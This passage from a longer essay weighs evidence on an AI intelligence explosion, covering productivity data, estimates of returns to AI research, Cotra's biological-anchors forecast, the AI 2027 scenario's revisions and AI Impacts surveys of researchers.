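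The economist Erik Brynjolfsson is more optimistic. As Ma (2026) reported in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, he thinks the economy is starting to benefit from its earlier investment in AI, and points to a doubling in productivity growth in 2025. But one good year could have other causes. In July, the Stanford tracker, from the laboratory Brynjolfsson directs, still showed no break in productivity growth.

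### A normal technology that spreads slowly

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect such a delay. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations have to change how they work before they can make good use of an invention.

Electric motors are the standard example, which Rinehart (2026) used in testimony to the US Senate. Manufacturers had arranged their factories around a large central engine that drove every machine through belts. Electricity made a better layout possible, but only for owners willing to redesign the building and the work.

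Something similar may be happening with AI. *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026), a report in the Chinese financial press, says that Furman divides companies into three groups. Some have become less productive because they pay staff to experiment with AI, with little result so far. Most have hardly begun to use it, and perhaps 10 per cent already get large gains. Furman expects labour productivity growth to rise from 1.5 to about 2.5 per cent a year as the others catch up, well below the 10 per cent some people in Silicon Valley hope for.

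Slow adoption is only part of the explanation, because the steps that AI does not improve also limit its effect. If a product takes two steps that cost the same, and AI makes one of them free, the product still costs half as much as before, however good the AI becomes. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) finds evidence consistent with both problems: companies have not reorganised enough to use AI well, and the tasks that AI does best may not be the ones that limit output.

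### Why an explosion might appear late in GDP

Someone who expects an intelligence explosion can accept all of this and reply that GDP is the wrong place to look for its beginning, because Good's loop would start inside a few AI companies. Bontadini and colleagues make a related distinction between the companies that produce AI, where each improvement can help create the next, and the rest of the economy, which has to reorganise before it benefits.

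A loop like this could go unnoticed for years. If an industry makes up 0.1 per cent of the economy and doubles in size every year, it adds 0.1 percentage points to growth in the first year, 0.8 in the fourth and 6.4 in the seventh. Nordhaus's simulation follows the same pattern. Although he assumed all the conditions for a singularity from the start, growth still took about 70 years to go off the chart.

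Both views therefore predict small effects on output in 2026, so Furman's estimate does little to decide between them. It does count against the expectation that AI this capable would already have transformed the economy. Supporters of an explosion could give the same reply every year, so they need to name signs that should appear before GDP rises.

Investment is one possible sign of an AI boom. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, note that the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, and that forecasters expected about twice as much in 2026. The firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. Wachter and Wachter calculate that spending on this scale makes sense if a boom would make the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive. But this shows what investors expect, and investors have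 been wrong before, as in the dotcom boom. The speed of AI research is a better sign, because an intelligence explosion cannot happen unless AI systems make that research much faster.

The normal-technology view also assumes that the slow spread of electricity is a good guide to the spread of AI, and this can be tested. Electricity spread slowly partly because people had to work out how to rebuild their factories, and an electric motor could not help them plan. AI systems can already do some of that kind of work. If companies that use AI to reorganise finish much faster than their competitors, electricity will be a poor guide to how long the rest of the economy takes.

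## Models that derive a date from the science of AI

An intelligence explosion might show up in economic statistics only after it was well under way, so some forecasters model AI research instead. They ask when machines will be able to do this research and whether progress would then speed up. The best-known model from 2020 predicted transformative AI around 2050. In November 2026, forecasters using a similar approach expected machines to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027.

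### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers argues in three steps, which he calls equivalence (there will be machines as intelligent as people), extension (machines more intelligent than any person will soon follow) and amplification (machines far more intelligent than those will follow soon after).

Chalmers argues for equivalence on the grounds that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that a simulation that behaves as intelligently as a person counts as AI. Some philosophers object that human thought is not computation, or that a simulated brain would not understand anything. Chalmers replies that if the brain uses some non-computational physical process, engineers could build machines that use it too, and that a machine that merely behaved like a superintelligence would still transform the world.

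Developers have since made great progress towards equivalence without simulating a brain. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the AI company Anthropic. AI systems wrote a few per cent of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80 per cent in May 2026. With only high-level human supervision, AI completed 1 per cent of the company's research and development in March 2026 and 26 per cent in August.

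Chalmers supports extension by pointing out that computer technology keeps improving, so it would be odd for progress to stop at the human level. He supports amplification with Good's reasoning about machines that design their own successors.

This reasoning shows that each machine could be better than the last, but not by how much. If every generation were 10 per cent more intelligent than the one before, intelligence would grow without limit. But if the gains were 10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5, and kept halving, intelligence would never rise more than about 21 per cent above its starting level. Amplification therefore needs a separate argument about the size of the gains.

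### Thorstad's objections to the growth claims

Thorstad thinks supporters have not provided that argument. The hypothesis requires very fast growth to continue until machines surpass people by as much as people surpass mice. He considers this improbable at the outset, so he wants many excellent reasons to believe it, not just a few suggestive ones.

The best reply is to divide the claim into testable parts. If machines can do AI research, and the returns to research are high enough, faster progress follows mathematically. Evidence for those two conditions is evidence for an intelligence explosion, even though nobody has seen one. Thorstad is still right to ask for strong evidence, because both conditions have to hold for a long time.

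His most important objection is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where people catch the easy fish first. In the 1950s, each billion dollars spent on drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. The productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014.

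Supporters reply that AI could increase the amount of research faster than ideas get harder to find. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that AI research effort is growing at least 25-fold a year, at least 600 times as fast as human research effort. Even if that growth slowed a hundredfold, the combined effort of people and AI would still grow far faster than before. This is a good answer for the next few years, but much of the growth comes from companies buying more computers, so the estimate doesn't show that AI could keep up the pace by improving its own software.

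Thorstad also points out that fast growth usually levels off, as population growth did. A supporter can answer that AI may still have a lot of room to improve before that happens. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares the computation needed to train a future model with an estimate of what a human brain uses to learn over a lifetime, about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. This comparison suggests that AI software might become 100,000 times more efficient, or double in efficiency about 17 times, before it reached a ceiling. Progress could stall well before then, and if every stopping point along the way is equally likely, the expected number of doublings is about eight.

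Another objection is that intelligence is hard to measure. Some supporters say that machine intelligence has already grown 33-million-fold in fifty years, which is the result of doubling every two years. Thorstad asks what "intelligence" could mean if that is true. Recent models avoid this problem by using the amount of computation an AI system needs for a given task. This is much easier to measure, but a system that does the same work with less computation is not necessarily more intelligent.

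### Returns to research effort

Most of this argument depends on one number, which economists call the **returns to research effort**, or *r*. It is the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research effort put into it doubles. Efficiency here means how much useful work the software does with a given amount of computation. For example, *r* is 1 if doubling all the research done so far makes the software twice as efficient, and 2 if it makes the software four times as efficient.

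Suppose AI does all the research, running on a fixed stock of computers. Software that is twice as efficient can then run twice as many AI researchers. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, because the extra researchers more than make up for ideas getting harder to find, and slows if *r* is below 1. In the simplest version, where researchers never duplicate one another's work, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before.

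| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling, if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 4 years 9 months |
| 1.0 | The same | 1 year |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 4 months |
| 1.9 | 28% shorter | 19 days |

In Chalmers's example of self-designing computers, each doubling takes the same amount of work. Thorstad disputes that assumption. Researchers can use *r* to measure how much harder the work gets.

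Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, made a new estimate and compared it with earlier ones.

| Evidence | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision, another study | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli, recent AI progress | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

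Chan and colleagues use the range from 1.2 to 1.9 for *r*. They calculate that if AI took over all AI research and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times faster within about 1.5 years. The group includes senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic, who know the research well but also have a stake in it. The result depends heavily on the value of *r*. By the simple formula above, a tenfold speed-up takes seven doublings of efficiency if *r* is 1.9, but 20 if it is 1.2, which is more than the 17 that the estimated ceiling allows.

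A value below 1 would not rule out a burst of progress. Chan and colleagues estimate that, once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, one leading company's computers could run the equivalent of at least several million top researchers, compared with the thousands these companies now employ. That increase could greatly speed up research for a while, even if the gains then faded.

### Efficiency is not enough

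Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, objects to treating research as a single quantity. In the usual model, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than a leading researcher in the field. Tadepalli's model instead separates efficiency, which determines how many AI researchers a company can run, from capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, people become the bottleneck on the tasks that AI can't do. If only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more tasks, and the number of AI researchers does not grow.

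Tadepalli estimated the returns for efficiency by comparing two growth rates. AI software became about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while the research staff at leading companies grew about 2.4-fold. Efficiency therefore doubled about 1.07 times for each doubling of staff.

To measure capability, Tadepalli used the **time horizon**, a measure from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. It is the time a skilled person would need for a task that an AI system has a 50 per cent chance of completing. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, Tadepalli estimated that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the work that people still have to do, so about 6 per cent would be left after three doublings. The estimated returns for capability are 3.45, well above the threshold of 1. But METR chose those tasks to test AI, so they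 may not reflect how AI researchers spend their time.

Tadepalli then ran the calculation 200,000 times with different plausible inputs, and 49 per cent of the runs led to an explosion. Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The speed of efficiency progress accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty, more than all the other inputs together. No explosion occurred in the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress, while 85 per cent of runs in the fastest fifth led to one.

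### Research also needs computers

The model includes only the computation used to run AI researchers. Developers also need computation to test ideas and train new systems, and a shortage of it could stop an explosion even if *r* is well above 1.

Chan and colleagues report that an explosion driven by software alone looks impossible if experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they have to. Some ideas that work in small experiments fail in large systems, but researchers can already predict some results in large systems from very small experiments. Training is also slow, since a single run can take three months or more, but developers can improve an existing system without starting again.

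*The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay by the research group Epoch AI, gives a reason to think estimates of *r* are too high. Some inventions improve efficiency more in larger training runs. In one set of experiments, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. Much of the progress that seems to come from a steady flow of new ideas may therefore come from using a few old ideas on bigger computers. AI researchers with a fixed stock of computers could not repeat those gains.

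The essay also gives a reason to think that estimates of *r* are too low. Many of them assume that the computation needed to train a system of a given ability falls threefold each year, while the essay's best guess is tenfold. A tenfold fall contains about twice as many halvings as a threefold one, so this correction alone would roughly double *r*. After weighing both points, the author still came to think an explosion less likely, but did not rule it out.

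The evidence does not support Thorstad's confidence that the hypothesis is false, or Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Most central estimates of *r* are above 1, but nearly all their ranges include values below 1, and the models leave out some of the most likely obstacles.

### Cotra's biological anchors

None of these estimates gives a date. For that, a forecaster also has to say how far away human-level AI is and how fast developers are getting there. The most influential attempt was a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy. Cotra wanted to know when people would build transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her method, known as **biological anchors**, works as follows:

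1. Estimate how much computation the human brain does.
2. Estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI system that does as much, using the technology of 2020.
3. Project how quickly developers' **effective compute** will grow. This is the computation they use for training, multiplied by gains in the efficiency of their algorithms. It grows when companies spend more, when chips get cheaper and when algorithms improve.
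4. Find the year in which effective compute reaches the amount needed.

The second step was the hardest, because nobody knew how much training a brain-like system would need. Cotra used several biological comparisons, or anchors, and gave each a weight. A low anchor was the computation that one human brain does while growing up. The highest was the computation done by every animal's nervous system during evolution, most of it by tiny worms called nematodes. The estimates in between were for a network about as powerful as the brain, and they varied with the length of the tasks it had to learn to plan.

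The last step is arithmetic. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train. Suppose that transformative AI needs 10³⁵, a gap of 12 orders of magnitude. The number of years needed to close the gap is 12 divided by the base-10 logarithm of the yearly growth factor. The gap closes in about 12 years if effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, and in about 18 if it grows 4.7-fold.

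Cotra's median date was around 2050. She included the computation needed to train the AI, whereas Moravec assumed that AI would arrive as soon as computers matched the brain's speed. But she still had to assume that more computation would produce the missing abilities. Chalmers had doubted this kind of forecast in 2010 because he thought the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms. On this point Cotra has done better than her critics, since AI has improved greatly as developers trained larger systems.

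### The post-mortem

The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* in February 2026. He thought that the date was about twenty years too late but that most of the reasoning had held up. He was not a neutral judge, because he had helped write AI 2027, a scenario with a much earlier date.

Alexander relied on John Crox, who checked Cotra's forecast and a later one by Tom Davidson against Epoch AI's data. Cotra and Davidson had predicted spending and chip prices well, but they had not accounted for training runs getting longer, so total computation grew faster than they expected. Their biggest mistake was expecting algorithms to become only about 30 per cent more efficient each year. Later estimates put the improvement at about 200 per cent a year, a threefold gain.

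The table applies these figures to the gap of 12 orders of magnitude. One row uses what the forecasters expected, which was that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year. The other rows correct one or both parts of that forecast.

| | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 3.6-fold | 22 |
| With the measured growth in computation | 4.7-fold | 18 |
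| With the measured progress in algorithms | 8.3-fold | 13 |
| With both | 10.7-fold | 12 |

The error in algorithmic progress alone therefore accounts for most of the delay. Cotra had warned that she had done "very little research" on this part of the model. Her main source was a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months, an improvement in efficiency of about 68 per cent a year. She lowered this figure, partly because she thought progress on a simple test would overstate progress towards transformative AI.

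The adjustment was in the wrong direction. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the obvious gains. But even the unadjusted figure would have been far too low, so excessive caution explains only part of the error.

Other people noticed the weakness early. A blogger called Nostalgebraist pointed out that the whole model depended on one or two rough guesses, including the one about algorithms. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought the model was overconfident because it used fixed values for uncertain quantities. It gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely. If Cotra had used a wide range of values for algorithmic progress, she would have had to give early dates a higher probability.

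### One bad number or a bad method?

Alexander concludes that getting one number wrong can ruin an otherwise good forecast. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors*, a reply on LessWrong, argues that the method itself was at fault. Multiplying several rough guesses works well if each is roughly right. If five guesses are each wrong by a factor of two, in random directions, the result will typically be wrong by a factor of less than five. But multiplying guesses does not help if one of them has no connection with the thing being estimated. The reply's example is the nematodes, because we can learn little from their nervous systems about how to train an AI system.

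Alexander answers that the extreme anchors cancelled out, and that removing them hardly changes the date. This is a better defense of the result than of the method, because forecasters can't count on two bad estimates to err in opposite directions by similar amounts.

Yudkowsky had criticised the report for a different reason. He expected researchers to find a new approach to AI well before 2050, which would make Cotra's calculation irrelevant. He was right that her date was too late, but it is less clear whether he was right about the reason. Around 2024, developers began training models to reason at length before answering, so that they could improve results by using more computation on each question. According to the LessWrong reply, this was the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind, while Alexander thinks it was too small to explain the error.

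A comment on the reply raises a more worrying possibility, that an institution can commission a long technical report and somehow get a conclusion that does not shock it. If Cotra had used a higher figure for algorithmic progress, the model would have produced an early date, and she might have looked harder for reasons to doubt it. There is no evidence that this happened, but the model had enough adjustable numbers to make it possible. Anyone who expects an early date could be biased in the same way.

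Even the corrected model's success is less impressive than it looks. Alexander says that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's figures. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, which also updated the model, shows how much other choices matter. It started from a forecast that AI would be able to automate the whole economy around 2040. The new growth figures moved that only to late 2034. It also assumed, largely as a guess, that the AI systems of 2024 could automate about 2.5 per cent of AI research tasks, which brought the date to late 2028. Its overall figure of 2030 is an average of three scenarios, dated from 2026 to 2035.

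The true rate of algorithmic progress is also unknown. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of about three- or fourfold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds gains of 16- to 60-fold a year when developers match abilities that others have already reached. Epoch AI's essay gives an 80 per cent chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold a year. If the computation used for training grows 3.6-fold a year, a rate in that range would close the gap of 12 orders of magnitude in 5 to 14 years.

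The number that made the 2020 forecast wrong is closely related to the one that causes most of the uncertainty in Tadepalli's model. Cotra's critics and successors have identified this weakness but have not yet fixed it. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent researchers challenge such models' assumptions, test how much each assumption affects the result, and compare the predictions with events.

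### AI 2027 and its revisions

The AI Futures Project has done more of this checking than most forecasters. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had asked people to stop saying "outside view", leads the group, and Eli Lifland is one of its main modellers. In April 2025 they and their colleagues published AI 2027, a detailed story in which AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year.

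*Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander's announcement of the scenario, explains that 2027 was the single year Kokotajlo thought most likely for an intelligence explosion. Many readers took it as the group's central forecast, but Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028, and other authors' medians ran into the early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as a fast scenario, at about the 80th percentile.

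The group has since revised its dates several times, not always for the same milestone. An **automated coder** is an AI system so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A **superhuman AI researcher** meets a higher standard. A company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
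|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | Kokotajlo's median 2028, most likely year 2027 |
| December 2025 | Fully autonomous coding | Early 2030s |
| December 2025 | Superintelligence | 2034 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median mid-2028, previously late 2029 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | Slightly earlier than in April |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027, according to all the authors |

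The December dates come from HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), a Romanian news report that followed *The Guardian*. It presents the revision as an expert changing his mind about doom and quotes Kokotajlo as saying things seemed to be going somewhat slower than in the scenario. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the dates forward again.

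*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario with events and found that the things it could measure had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace at 70 to 90 per cent, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. Progress was therefore slower than the scenario predicted, but not drastically slower, even though many critics had called the scenario science fiction.

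The average combines very different results, however. OpenAI's yearly revenue had reached about $20 billion, slightly more than predicted, while benchmark scores rose more slowly than expected. The measure furthest behind was how much AI was speeding up AI research, which matters most for an intelligence explosion. The authors decided that they had overestimated this speed-up at the start of 2025, and that by the end of the year it had only reached about their original estimate for the start.

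### How the dates move

A simple calculation in the August update shows how sensitive the dates are. It starts with **uplift**, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work. Uplift is 1 when AI gives no help, so the calculation extrapolates the amount above 1. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the amount above 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would need an uplift of about 20. The amount above 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date in the spring of 2028.

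The forecast date depends heavily on the doubling time. Surveys of Anthropic's staff, adjusted for one unusually strong model, suggested about 3.5 months. With that figure, the automated coder arrives around the end of 2027. Kokotajlo chose five months partly because he gave weight to colleagues' view that progress was slower. Staff may also overestimate how much AI helps them, but a constant exaggeration would affect the starting level more than the doubling time.

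In November the group shortened its forecasts sharply. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) attributes the change mainly to a new report from METR. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put events five months ahead of AI 2027. Under their most aggressive model in August, the chance of such a large effect by November had been less than 4 per cent.

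They then tried several ways of estimating when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. Extending recent trends in straight lines gave dates between July and December 2027, and extending what employees said about their own productivity gave mid-2028. The median was February 2027 in the runs of their full model that matched METR's estimate. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They assumed in all these forecasts that nobody would deliberately slow AI development. They published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

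### Responsive or unconstrained?

The table exaggerates the swings in the group's forecasts, from 2027 to the 2030s and back to 2027, because it mixes milestones and authors. In August, Kokotajlo gave an even chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By November he expected one in 2027, so his date for the same milestone had moved by roughly a year. Changes of this size are not surprising given how little anyone knows about the inputs.

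Revising a forecast in both directions is also a good sign. If forecasters always moved their dates in the same direction, they could predict their next revision and should make it immediately. The AI Futures Project moved its dates later when the progress it measured fell behind its scenario, and earlier when new evidence arrived. It also published its assumptions and graded its own forecasts, which made its mistakes easy to find.

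The size of the surprise in November is more troubling. Cotra's model gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates that many now expect, and the AI Futures Project's model gave less than 4 per cent to something that its authors believed had happened three months later. Forecasters who allowed enough for their own ignorance would rarely be this surprised. The sensible response is to widen the range of dates, but the authors moved it earlier and were confident enough to name a single year.

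The new evidence is also less firm than the figure of 1.7 suggests. METR said it would not be surprised if progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times its historical rate. At the bottom of that range, AI would account for a speed-up of about 1.2, the same figure the authors used for May, so little would have changed in six months. The measure that was furthest behind the scenario in August put events ahead of it in November. AI may have improved that quickly, or the estimates may be very noisy.

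The agreement among the group's methods is only limited reassurance. Several of them extrapolate a few months of data from one company, Anthropic, and much of that data comes from employees judging their own work. If Anthropic is unusual, or if its staff are too enthusiastic, all these methods will give dates that are too early.

People can check the 2027 forecast soon, which is a great advantage over Cotra's. If the forecast's full model is right, AI's contribution to the speed of research should rise well above 1.7 in the first months of 2027. If it is still about 1.7 that summer and nobody has deliberately slowed development, there will be strong evidence against the forecast before its deadline.

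## Surveys of AI researchers

Asking large numbers of AI researchers when they expect human-level AI is a broader way to consult the science than relying on one company's staff. AI Impacts has done this four times since 2016, and the year by which the combined answers give a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI has moved from 2061 to 2042. How much weight that estimate deserves depends on what the researchers are expert in.

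### When to trust an expert

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson who cannot follow the technical arguments should choose between experts who disagree. He listed five things to go on:

- how well each side argues and answers objections
- how many other experts agree with each side
- what qualified judges think of the experts, including their credentials
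- what interests or biases the experts have
- the experts' track records.

Surveys of AI researchers collect their opinions without the arguments behind them. Goldman warned that extra experts add little if they only repeat what others think. A paper at a leading conference shows that someone can do AI research, but forecasting AI is a different skill. Goldman thought track records might be the layperson's best evidence of expertise, because anyone can see whether an eclipse arrives on time without knowing how the astronomer predicted it. Someone who defers to AI researchers because of their track record is therefore relying on the record of past predictions.

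Psychologists have studied which experts have good track records. In *Competence in Experts* (1992), James Shanteau found that chess masters and livestock judges do well while stockbrokers and clinical psychologists do badly, and he attributed the difference to their tasks. Experts do better when they judge things rather than human behaviour, meet similar problems repeatedly and find out whether they were right. Kahneman and Gary Klein, a psychologist who admired the intuition of experienced firefighters, had long disagreed about expert judgement. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that people can trust an expert's judgement when the environment is regular enough to learn from and the expert has practised for a long time with quick, clear feedback.

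AI researchers often get feedback on their experiments within days, but most will have retired before they get any on a forecast for 2061. The date also depends on human behaviour, including how much investors and governments spend. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that only 7.6 per cent of those surveyed in 2023 had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people. This suggests that enthusiasts did not dominate the survey, but it also means that most respondents were giving a quick opinion on a question outside their normal work.

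### How the surveys work

AI Impacts invites people who have recently published at leading AI venues to take its surveys. It drew them from two conferences in 2016 and 2022, and from five conferences and a journal from 2023 on. In 2023 it offered $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes, and kept the invitation vague so that people with strong views would not be especially likely to reply. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the results of the latest survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 but did not publish until September 2026.

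| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance, "all tasks" | 50% chance, "all occupations" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The "all tasks" column gives the date people usually quote. This is the date for high-level machine intelligence, which exists when unaided machines can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This standard is stricter than matching people at mental work because it includes physical jobs such as wiring a house.

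Each respondent pairs three years with probabilities, such as a 10 per cent chance by 2030, 50 per cent by 2045 and 90 per cent by 2080. The analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's answers, average all the curves, and find the year in which the average reaches 50 per cent. That year may differ from the typical researcher's estimate. If three people give AI a 90, a 40 and a 20 per cent chance of arriving by 2047, the average is 50 per cent, but only one thinks it likely by then. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement.

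### All tasks or all occupations

AI Impacts asked a smaller group when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The dates for occupations were between 56 and 104 years later than those for tasks, even though an occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation.

Sarma and colleagues describe the occupations question as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. But AI Impacts told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, so if deployment explains the gap, many of them misread the question. Respondents also answered the occupations question only after giving dates for four particular jobs and naming one they thought would be among the last to be automated, which may have made the obstacles more vivid. Only the "all tasks" question told them to assume that science would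 continue without major disruption. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what accounts for the gap.

A smaller change of wording also affected the forecasts. Half the respondents gave the year in which the chance of high-level machine intelligence would reach 50 per cent, and the other half gave the chance by particular years. In 2023, the first group's answers put it 17 years away, in about 2040, and the second group's put it 34 years away, in about 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two sets of answers.

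Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how much of the distance to human level their own area of AI had covered since they joined it, and assumed that progress would continue at the same pace. The resulting median was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for all tasks than to the 93 for all occupations. That is some reason to prefer the earlier date, but someone arguing for a late one could still cite the same researchers' forecast of 2116.

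In each of the first three surveys, researchers who earned their undergraduate degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence significantly sooner than those who earned theirs in North America. Both groups had access to much the same published research, so something other than the science was affecting their answers.

### The move to 2047

The forecast date for human-level AI hardly changed for years. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) reported a date of 2060, based on a late 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers that included some who had answered in 2016. The date then moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which were about fourteen months apart. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two. Recruiting from more venues does not explain the change, because researchers from the original two conferences gave much the same answers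 as everyone else.

The researchers changed their minds much less about particular abilities. For the 32 tasks in both surveys, the expected dates moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 moved later. Excitement about ChatGPT may have affected the researchers' general impression of AI more than their technical judgement. But ChatGPT also showed that a single system could do many things, which is a good reason to expect general AI sooner even if no particular task looks much easier.

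The predicted wait for high-level machine intelligence fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024, so these researchers did not keep predicting that it was the same number of years away. All three revisions moved the predicted date earlier, which suggests that the researchers were slow to take in the evidence.

Opinion has probably moved again since December 2024. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, describes a poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026. About 22 per cent said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) already existed, and another 24 per cent expected it within two years. The sample is small and the definition covers only intellectual tasks, so these answers are not directly comparable with the 2042 date. More than half of the respondents also thought that reaching AGI would take a fundamental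 breakthrough.

### Do researchers expect an explosion?

AI Impacts also asked what would happen after high-level machine intelligence arrives, which matters more for the Singularity hypothesis than the arrival date. It described a feedback loop in which AI does nearly all research and makes technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct.

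Answers about specific periods were more cautious. The median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and a 60 per cent chance within thirty. This fits Chalmers's version of the argument, in which each step may take decades, much better than it fits a sudden explosion. These medians were the same in 2022 and 2023, even though researchers changed their forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive over that year.

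The answer may depend on which researchers one asks. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the companies building the most advanced AI. Goldman's list does not settle which group to believe. Company staff see unreleased systems, but they also have money and reputations at stake. Academics, in turn, became wary of predictions after the "AI winters", periods when earlier overpromising had given the field a bad name, according to *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026).

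The surveys give more weight to academics. In a check on the 2023 sample, people working in industry were only 61 per cent as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Portfolio adds that the 2024 survey probably under-represents the leading companies, because they now publish less at the venues AI Impacts draws its list from. If those companies' staff are right about the pace of progress, the surveys' dates will be too late.

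### Scoring the milestones

Nobody can yet check the forecasts of when high-level machine intelligence will arrive, but the surveys also covered narrower milestones. A milestone counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could achieve it within a year if it chose to. The table compares some of the milestone forecasts with what has happened.

| Survey | Milestone | 50% chance by | What happened |
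|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | About 2022 | Late: no robot could do this in 2022 |
| 2016 | Write a history essay that would get a high grade at high school | 2026 | Early: chatbots could do this by 2023 |
| 2023 | Build a website that takes payments, without human help | 2028 | Early: AI agents could do this by 2026 |
| 2023 | Solve a long-open mathematical problem | 2050 | Early: 2026 |
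| December 2024 | Solve a long-open mathematical problem | About 2054 | Early: 2026 |

The mathematics question gave as an example the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems that each carry a $1 million reward. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reported that the 2023 forecast was 27 years, and *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives the later forecast. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November.

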